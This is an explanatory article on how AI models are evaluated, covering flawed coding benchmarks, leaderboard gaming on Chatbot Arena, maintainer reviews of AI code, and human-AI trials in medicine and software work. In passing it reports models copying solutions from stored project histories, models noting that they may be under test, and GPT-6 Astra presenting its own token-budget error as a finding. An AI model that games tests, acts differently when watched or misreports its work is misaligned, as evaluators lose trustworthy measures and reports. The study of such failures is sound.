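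These results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much that helped, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered or how many points this added. The two flaws are worse together than either is alone. An over-strict test that no model can pass lowers every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. But once some models remember the name that the test requires, a model that has read more of Django's history can outscore one that programs better.

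OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from the company Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited this benchmark and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

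The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some of these passes would have been easy, because the engineers classified 9.4% of the tasks as having tests too weak to reject incomplete repairs. Others may have involved copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' stored histories. Flaws in a test can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and readers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

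OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones stay in use. The second audit came out in the week OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. But the tasks it audited are public, so its rivals can check the findings.

### When the best models tie

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks with the index

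$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. It was at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They treat a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, to stop very large tests from dominating. For example, if the top five models score between 88% and 90% on a test with 2,500 questions, they treat it as having 50 questions and get an index of 0.90, or very high saturation. With the real number of questions, the index would be 0.006, or very low. When they used the full number on all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation band,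 although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found that smaller and older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age wasn't statistically significant until they allowed for other factors. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. They sensibly warn designers not to rely on secrecy alone, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy makes no difference.

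Saturation can also be good news. If every advice tool on the market recognised every danger sign in pregnancy, a test of danger signs would not help a clinic choose between tools, but the clinic would still want to keep the test as a minimum requirement.

### Picking the best entry

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions. Visitors write their own prompts, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and software turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

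Every rating contains some luck, so choosing the highest of several ratings favors lucky ones. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error on those two ratings overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it picks its best entry. The margins were about 21 points either way, and if a company entered 27 identical copies with margins that wide, the best would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes shrink the advantage, and LMArena puts it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Votes cast after the choice remove the advantage, because the earlier luck doesn't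 affect them. Under the April 2026 rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still allows several private versions, but it labels a privately tested model's score preliminary until enough new votes come in after the model's release.

New votes don't help if a company has tuned its model to please the voters. In April 2025, Arena said that the version of Llama 4 on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version as a separate entry. The votes for the customised version may have been sincere, but they measured how much people liked a model that differed from the one they could download.

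Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on Arena data helps. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a model as judge, so the result doesn't show that ratings on the live leaderboard would rise as much. That objection is fair. Several of the researchers also work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The experiment still shows that training on one kind of question can double a model's score on it without much improvement on other tasks.

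### The case for benchmarks

The clinic could rerun its fifty stored complaints within minutes of every change to its tool, while a trial with patients might take a year. Two companies can also compare results on the same benchmark without any contact with each other. Salaudeen and colleagues, who criticise many claims based on benchmarks, accept that training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too.

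Faults in benchmarks are also becoming easier to find. AI models helped inspect both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI says searching for flaws on this scale used to be too costly or impractical.

Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared 4,395 open models on 19 small tests from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.64, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Part of this correlation comes from size, since larger models do better on most tasks, but the average was still 0.48 after adjusting for size.

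To find out what the tests have in common, psychologists use factor models, which explain many scores by a few hidden abilities:

$$B = LF + E$$

Here $B$ holds every model's score on every test, $F$ holds each model's hidden abilities, $L$ gives how much each test depends on each ability, and $E$ is measurement error. When Kearns fitted this statistical model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. The factor tracked the models' size, and Kearns argues that it mostly reflects size. Earlier researchers had interpreted such a factor as general ability.

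Kearns's alternative makes the hidden abilities depend on model size and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve, because no score can go above 100%. It produced three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first is strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third in keeping track of several steps. Kearns credits the inclusion of size for breaking up the dominant factor. But a version with the S-shaped curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to be the main reason the factor broke up.

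This approach lets evaluators check construct validity with numbers. Tests meant to measure the same ability should depend on the same factor, and tests of different abilities should depend on different factors. Using many tests for an estimate also reduces the effect of errors in any one of them. The new model predicted scores on unseen tests with a smaller average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.64$).

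The statistics also don't settle what the factors mean, because Kearns had to interpret them after seeing which tests they affected. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers first need a theory of how reasoning should relate to other capabilities, so that scores can contradict it. Contamination could also produce correlations, if larger models remember more of the answers to every test. All 19 tests are artificial puzzles, so agreement among them can't show that any of them predicts how a model will do at work.

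### Which weaknesses can be repaired

Wrong answers and bad graders can be fixed, but one round of checking may not be enough. It was not enough for SWE-bench Verified, even though three experts had approved every problem. A rule that entrants publish every result or wait for new votes would be enough to fix selective submission. Harder and larger tests fix saturation, but only until models catch up.

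Contamination and tuning are harder to get rid of, because the attention from customers and investors that makes a benchmark useful also gives developers a reason to train for it. New private questions help for a time, but outsiders have more trouble finding errors in them. FrontierMath kept nearly all of its problems private, and 42% of them needed correcting or deleting. The problems weren't completely private either, since OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

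Some weaknesses would remain even if a test had no flaws. Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. If they behave differently in those cases, a good score is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

A test of a model alone also leaves out everyone who acts on its answers, such as the clinic's nurses. Even perfect tests of whether code works wouldn't show whether a project's maintainers would accept it. To establish predictive validity, evaluators have to compare scores with what happens outside the test. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 31% of papers compared their benchmark with even a more realistic setting.

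## Comparisons of test scores with experts' acceptance of the work

An automatic checker and the person who has to use a piece of work can disagree about whether it is good enough. Evaluators can measure how often this happens by having both judge the same AI outputs. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published a study of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. METR showed the projects' maintainers repairs that AI agents had already written and asked whether they would merge them into the project's main code.

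### Four maintainers and 296 AI-written changes

Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The others work on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 296 changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, for a separate check.

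The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the problem was new. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written it. They accepted the change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards a version they would merge. They didn't require new tests, as they usually would, because the agents hadn't been told to write any. They also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change, because those checks wouldn't work on such old versions of the code.

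Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them this time, but rated the average human-written change as 90% of the way to being mergeable. This suggests that many of their objections were about details that maintainers disagree about.

To allow for this, METR divides every acceptance rate by the human baseline:

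$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{raw rate}}{0.68}$$

A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% has an adjusted rate of 50%, because maintainers accepted its changes half as often as human-written ones. The same adjustment leaves test scores unchanged, since all the human-written changes pass the tests.

On average, test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while the maintainers would have merged repairs to about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the repairs that pass. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

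### How far to trust the adjustment

Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of good repairs only if maintainers accept 68% of good repairs and never accept a bad one. Suppose they accept a bad repair with probability $f$. If $g$ is the share of repairs that are good and $r$ is the raw acceptance rate, then

$$r = 0.68\,g + f\,(1-g) \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{r-f}{0.68-f}$$

If maintainers accept one in ten bad repairs, a raw acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the agents' repairs are good, and the adjusted figure of 50% is too high. The adjusted figure could also be too low. METR concedes that maintainers may have recognised some human-written changes because their projects already contain them, which would have raised the baseline.

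The baseline also rests on only 47 changes, of which 32 were accepted. The 95% Wilson interval for that acceptance rate is 54% to 80%, and METR's standard error excludes this uncertainty. Across that range, the average gap would be about 15 to 29 points. The gap seems real, but its size is less certain than a standard error of 2.7 suggests.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests. Some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs, so this assumption could have made the gap look too large. METR used the 31 failed repairs, which covered 27 problems, to check the assumption. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid repair for only one of those problems. The sample wasn't random, but correcting for that error rate hardly changed the results.

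### Why maintainers turned down code that passed

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The least serious was code quality, meaning the repair was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other repairs solved the problem but broke something else in the project. In the most serious cases, the repair didn't properly solve the problem, even though it had passed the tests.

The balance between these reasons differed from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more repairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also more often found repairs that passed the tests and didn't work. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was little higher than 3.7 Sonnet's. On many problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote a repair that worked but was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the code. GPT-5's code quality was substantially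 worse than that of the Anthropic models.

Changing the judge may change which model looks best. METR also expressed its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Repairs that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
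| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. The individual figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR trusts only the large overall drop. Still, GPT-5's fall is consistent with the complaints about its code.

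### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed.

The gap may also have widened simply because more repairs passed the tests. Even if maintainers always accepted the same share of passing repairs, the gap in points would grow as more passed. METR's raw and adjusted trends imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Each yearly rise was roughly half of the measure's average, which was 58% for test scores and 33% for adjusted acceptance, so there is no sign that maintainers accepted a shrinking share of passing repairs.

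Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a review. OpenAI similarly says that the original work behind benchmarks drawn from open-source projects often involved long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. It studied one benchmark with one scaffold, and the newest model it tested is now more than a year old.

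### Writing the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark

FrontierCode addresses the same question for newer models. Its developer, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. These maintainers write down in advance what they would require. Tests and a language model, rather than the maintainers, then check the models' code against those criteria.

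Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score that also counts less important qualities, such as readability. A model's average score therefore isn't the share of its code that a maintainer would merge, which should be at least as high as the score if the criteria are right.

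Several checks cover things ordinary tests miss. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. The grader can also limit which files the agent changes. A language model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so that the grader doesn't reject a correct repair over an unexpected function name.

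One task asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. Users would see the same text, but if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. This solution fails the maintainer's criteria.

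Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The models' order changed between versions of the benchmark. SWE-2 was third of eight on FrontierCode 1.1 with 50.0% and sixth on 2.0 with 23.9%.

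A human baseline like METR's would make these scores easier to interpret. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged versions. Some code that maintainers accepted would probably fail FrontierCode's blockers, so scoring 100% may require meeting a higher standard than human contributors do. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. In its benchmark review *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI gives the verdict "Not enough info".

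### Comparing AI work with a professional's

Few kinds of work outside programming can be checked automatically. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers tasks in 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, just under half.

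This comparison scores the model's work against a professional's. If the two were equally good and the judges had to pick a winner, the model would win about half the time, so a score of 50% means equal quality, not a 50% failure rate. A win doesn't guarantee that a client would accept the work, since the professional's version might have needed revision too.

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the industries that contribute most to US GDP. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that this is a mistake, because AI's effects are spread very unevenly across the economy and the best models already aren't worth their price for many tasks. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That choice suits investors who want to know where the best models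 will earn money, but a government office deciding whether to use AI for its paperwork would learn more from GDPval.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one by a paid professional and calculate the share that are at least as good. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

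The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. (The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better scaffolds, so the models don't account for the whole rise.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, released within weeks of each other, both use human judges to compare AI work with a professional's. The best models scored nearly 50% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, most likely because the latter's freelance projects were much harder for AI. Readers can therefore learn little from an acceptance rate about the work they have in mind unless the tasks resemble it.

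### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Employers can test AI on their own tasks, where they already know what work they would accept. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each of six models got about the same background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

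*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. None of the work was good enough to use as it stood, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of it if a person had submitted it.

The two results are compatible because experts may send work back over one unmet requirement. Failures compound across requirements as they do across an agent's steps. A model that independently met each of ten requirements 65% of the time would meet all ten about 1% of the time. The requirements also differ in difficulty. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

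In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic checker might confirm that the experiment ran and the report was complete, but a reader who trusted the report would draw a false conclusion.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) retested six models, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for employees.

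The way Epoch chooses its tasks makes such a result more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the tasks that remain. This helps identify what still needs a person, but it understates how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over. The results are also weak evidence about other employers, because they cover so few tasks from one small organisation.

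### What acceptance leaves out

A person who reviews work can notice faults that nobody thought to write a test for, as the maintainers did with repairs that passed but didn't solve the problem. The review takes time, though, and an acceptance rate doesn't include that cost. Suppose a maintainer needs $w$ minutes to write a repair and $v$ minutes to review one from an agent, and accepts the agent's repair with probability $a$. If the maintainer starts from scratch after each rejection, using the agent takes $v + (1-a)w$ minutes on average. It saves time only if

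$$v < a\,w$$

In METR's study, maintainers accepted about 39% of the repairs that passed the tests. At that rate, reviewing a repair that takes 30 minutes to write by hand would have to take less than 12 minutes for the agent to save time. The unadjusted rate is the right one here because an inconsistent rejection takes as much of the maintainer's time as a deserved one. A rejected repair may still be a useful start, which would make the agent more worthwhile. METR suggests that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions makes the result of its earlier trial, in which developers were slower with AI, slightly less surprising.

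Accepting a change is also partly a prediction. The maintainer who blocked the mixed use of `LOG_WARNING` expected it to cause trouble later, but nobody has to change that function, and the trouble may never come. Other faults may appear only months after a change is accepted. To check such predictions, a project would have to follow accepted changes and count how many needed repair or removal.

METR warns that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more of their code. If maintainers become more relaxed about style, acceptance rates will rise even if the code doesn't improve. An evaluator could detect this by asking maintainers to review some of the same old changes each year, much as METR used its 47 human-written changes.

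The people who accept work are often not the people it is for. A program's user may never notice the untidy code that made a maintainer reject a repair, and may have no use for a feature that the maintainer merged. A hospital might accept every referral letter that the clinic's tool drafts because the letters are complete and clear, even if one is for a woman who didn't need to travel. The hospital would never see a letter for the woman whose headache the tool had dismissed.

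## Trials in which people use AI on set tasks

A nurse who uses the clinic's tool decides what to type, reads the reply and chooses what to do about it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that evaluators should more often score how well a person and an AI system do a task together. They call this a centaur evaluation, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth.

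### Scoring the person and the AI together

An evaluator who plans a centaur evaluation has to decide who takes part and how much training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where both researchers work, writes the score as

$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

Here $Y$ is the score of a person working with model $i$, $K$ is the number of tokens the model may use, and $L$ is the number of minutes the person spends. $Y$ is the person's score alone when $K$ is zero, and the model's score alone when $L$ is zero. Uplift is the joint score minus the person's score alone, and an uplift study is an experiment that measures it.

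Suppose the tool alone scores 90% on a benchmark of written cases. The clinic's nurses choose the right care for 70% of patients without the tool and 75% with it, so its uplift is 5 percentage points. A better model might help little until the clinic finds out why the nurses gained so little from this one.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and they are harder to reproduce than automated tests. The lab gives these as reasons why centaur evaluations are still rare, and its own are still in preparation. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want more of them partly because they think that testing models without people steers developers towards replacing workers. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. An evaluator who rejects that argument may still need the joint score, because nurses will be using the tool in any clinic that buys it.

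### Medical advice for 1,298 people

Researchers at the University of Oxford measured all three scores for medical advice in a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from August to October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best next step from five options, which ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

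The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, and each group produced 600 answers. For each scenario, participants chose a next step and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers counted an answer as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

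To get scores for the models alone, the researchers gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using any of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

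The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group named one. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing care. Across all participants, 43.0% of these choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was. By the Stanford lab's definition, the uplift was negative for naming conditions and close to zero for choosing care.

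### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the medical conditions mentioned. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, or 69% on average, compared with 95% when the researchers pasted in the case themselves. The participants' written answers included a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases.

The first loss came largely from what people left out of their messages. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. Two models focused on a minor detail in a message, and another recommended an American phone number and the Australian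 emergency line in the same conversation.

The second loss came when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Wrong entries carried no penalty, so someone who copied every suggestion would have been scored as correct about 69% of the time. The scoring rule therefore favours long lists, and if the models working alone listed more conditions than people did, part of the gap comes from the rule.

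### Opposite advice about one headache

Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, sent GPT-4o similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to seek emergency care.

Only the person who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly, as Bean and colleagues explain in a note to the transcripts. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. But the first message should have been alarming too, because the same symptoms can mean meningitis, which was also on the doctors' list for this case.

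With only one reply to each message, an evaluator can't tell whether the replies differed because of the missing word or by chance. Sending each message a hundred times could help the evaluator find out. If the first message almost always got the dangerous advice, the remedy would be a model that asks how the headache began. If both messages got a mixture of replies, the remedy would have to reduce the variation itself.

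### Why exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict the results

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked the 236 questions about conditions in their scenarios. The models usually beat the pass mark of 60%, and their exam accuracy was higher than their users' in 56 of 60 comparisons. Exam accuracy was largely unrelated to how well people did on the matching scenario. In several cases the model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored under 20%.

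An exam question states the relevant facts in medical language and offers a short list of answers. Nobody has to work out which symptoms matter or pick out the right suggestion from a conversation, so an exam doesn't measure either of the losses in the trial. Some of the weak correlation may also be noise, since only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered the bleed around the brain. With ten questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. This noise wouldn't explain why people did so much worse overall.

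Simulated patients did not reproduce the human results, although they seem closer to real use. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each pairing of scenario and model, and told it to use plain language and invent no symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time, well above the human figures. They also varied too little, choosing the right next step in all ten conversations or in none for 26 of the 30 pairings.

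The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. Where simulated patients' accuracy on the next step was 10 points higher, people's accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because they come from ten scenarios per model, but they are still a reason for caution about agent benchmarks such as τ-bench, in which language models play the customers.

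The trial's participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 for reading about someone else's symptoms, so they may have taken less care than a worried patient would, or thought more clearly. The 2,400 answers cover only ten common complaints, and more participants wouldn't have shown how people do with others. The statistical tests treat each answer as independent although most people gave two, but the difference in identifying medical conditions is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this.

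People who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group at choosing care and did worse at naming medical conditions. They were still more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Experienced developers at work on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR tested what happens when experienced developers use AI. The 16 developers earned $150 an hour for working on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average.

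Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers could use AI on 136 of them. On those tasks, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, though they could also choose not to use AI.

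Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI can inflate other measures of productivity. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. Becker and colleagues measured time instead:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

The time included making any changes that a reviewer asked for. Most of the work went through the project's normal review, so the trial largely measured how long people took to produce work that reviewers would accept.

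$S$ was 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The table applies this result and people's earlier expectations to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (95% interval 102 to 139) |

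The interval nearly reaches 100, which would mean no effect, so the trial is better evidence against a large speedup than for a slowdown of any particular size. The unadjusted averages differed by 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted this to 19% because the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable output, and unwritten conventions unavailable to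 the AI.

All five explanations fit expert developers working on mature projects. Becker and colleagues say the results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Inexperience with the tools is a less likely explanation for the slowdown. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, but those who had were slowed about as much, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

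### Measured speed and believed speed

After the study, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. They were still fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI.

A developer does each task only once, so nobody can compare how long the same task takes with and without AI. Some of the developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. Their misjudgment is a problem for any company that measures AI's benefits by asking staff how much time they save, because a survey of these 16 people would have suggested that AI saved them time when it actually slowed them down.

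### A follow-up that many developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. The intervals both included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

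METR calls these figures an unreliable signal, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost people who expected the most from AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because the same work would take 20 hours without it.

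Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most from the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR considered other problems less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran an agent in the background while doing something else found it hard to say how long either job had taken. Some also chose different kinds of work once they had agents, in which case speed and value can differ. In a 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR therefore tried to measure how much more value they were creating with AI, not how much faster they worked. For example, someone may use AI to build a data dashboard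 in a fraction of the usual time, but if the dashboard wasn't worth building by hand, the hours saved overstate the benefit.

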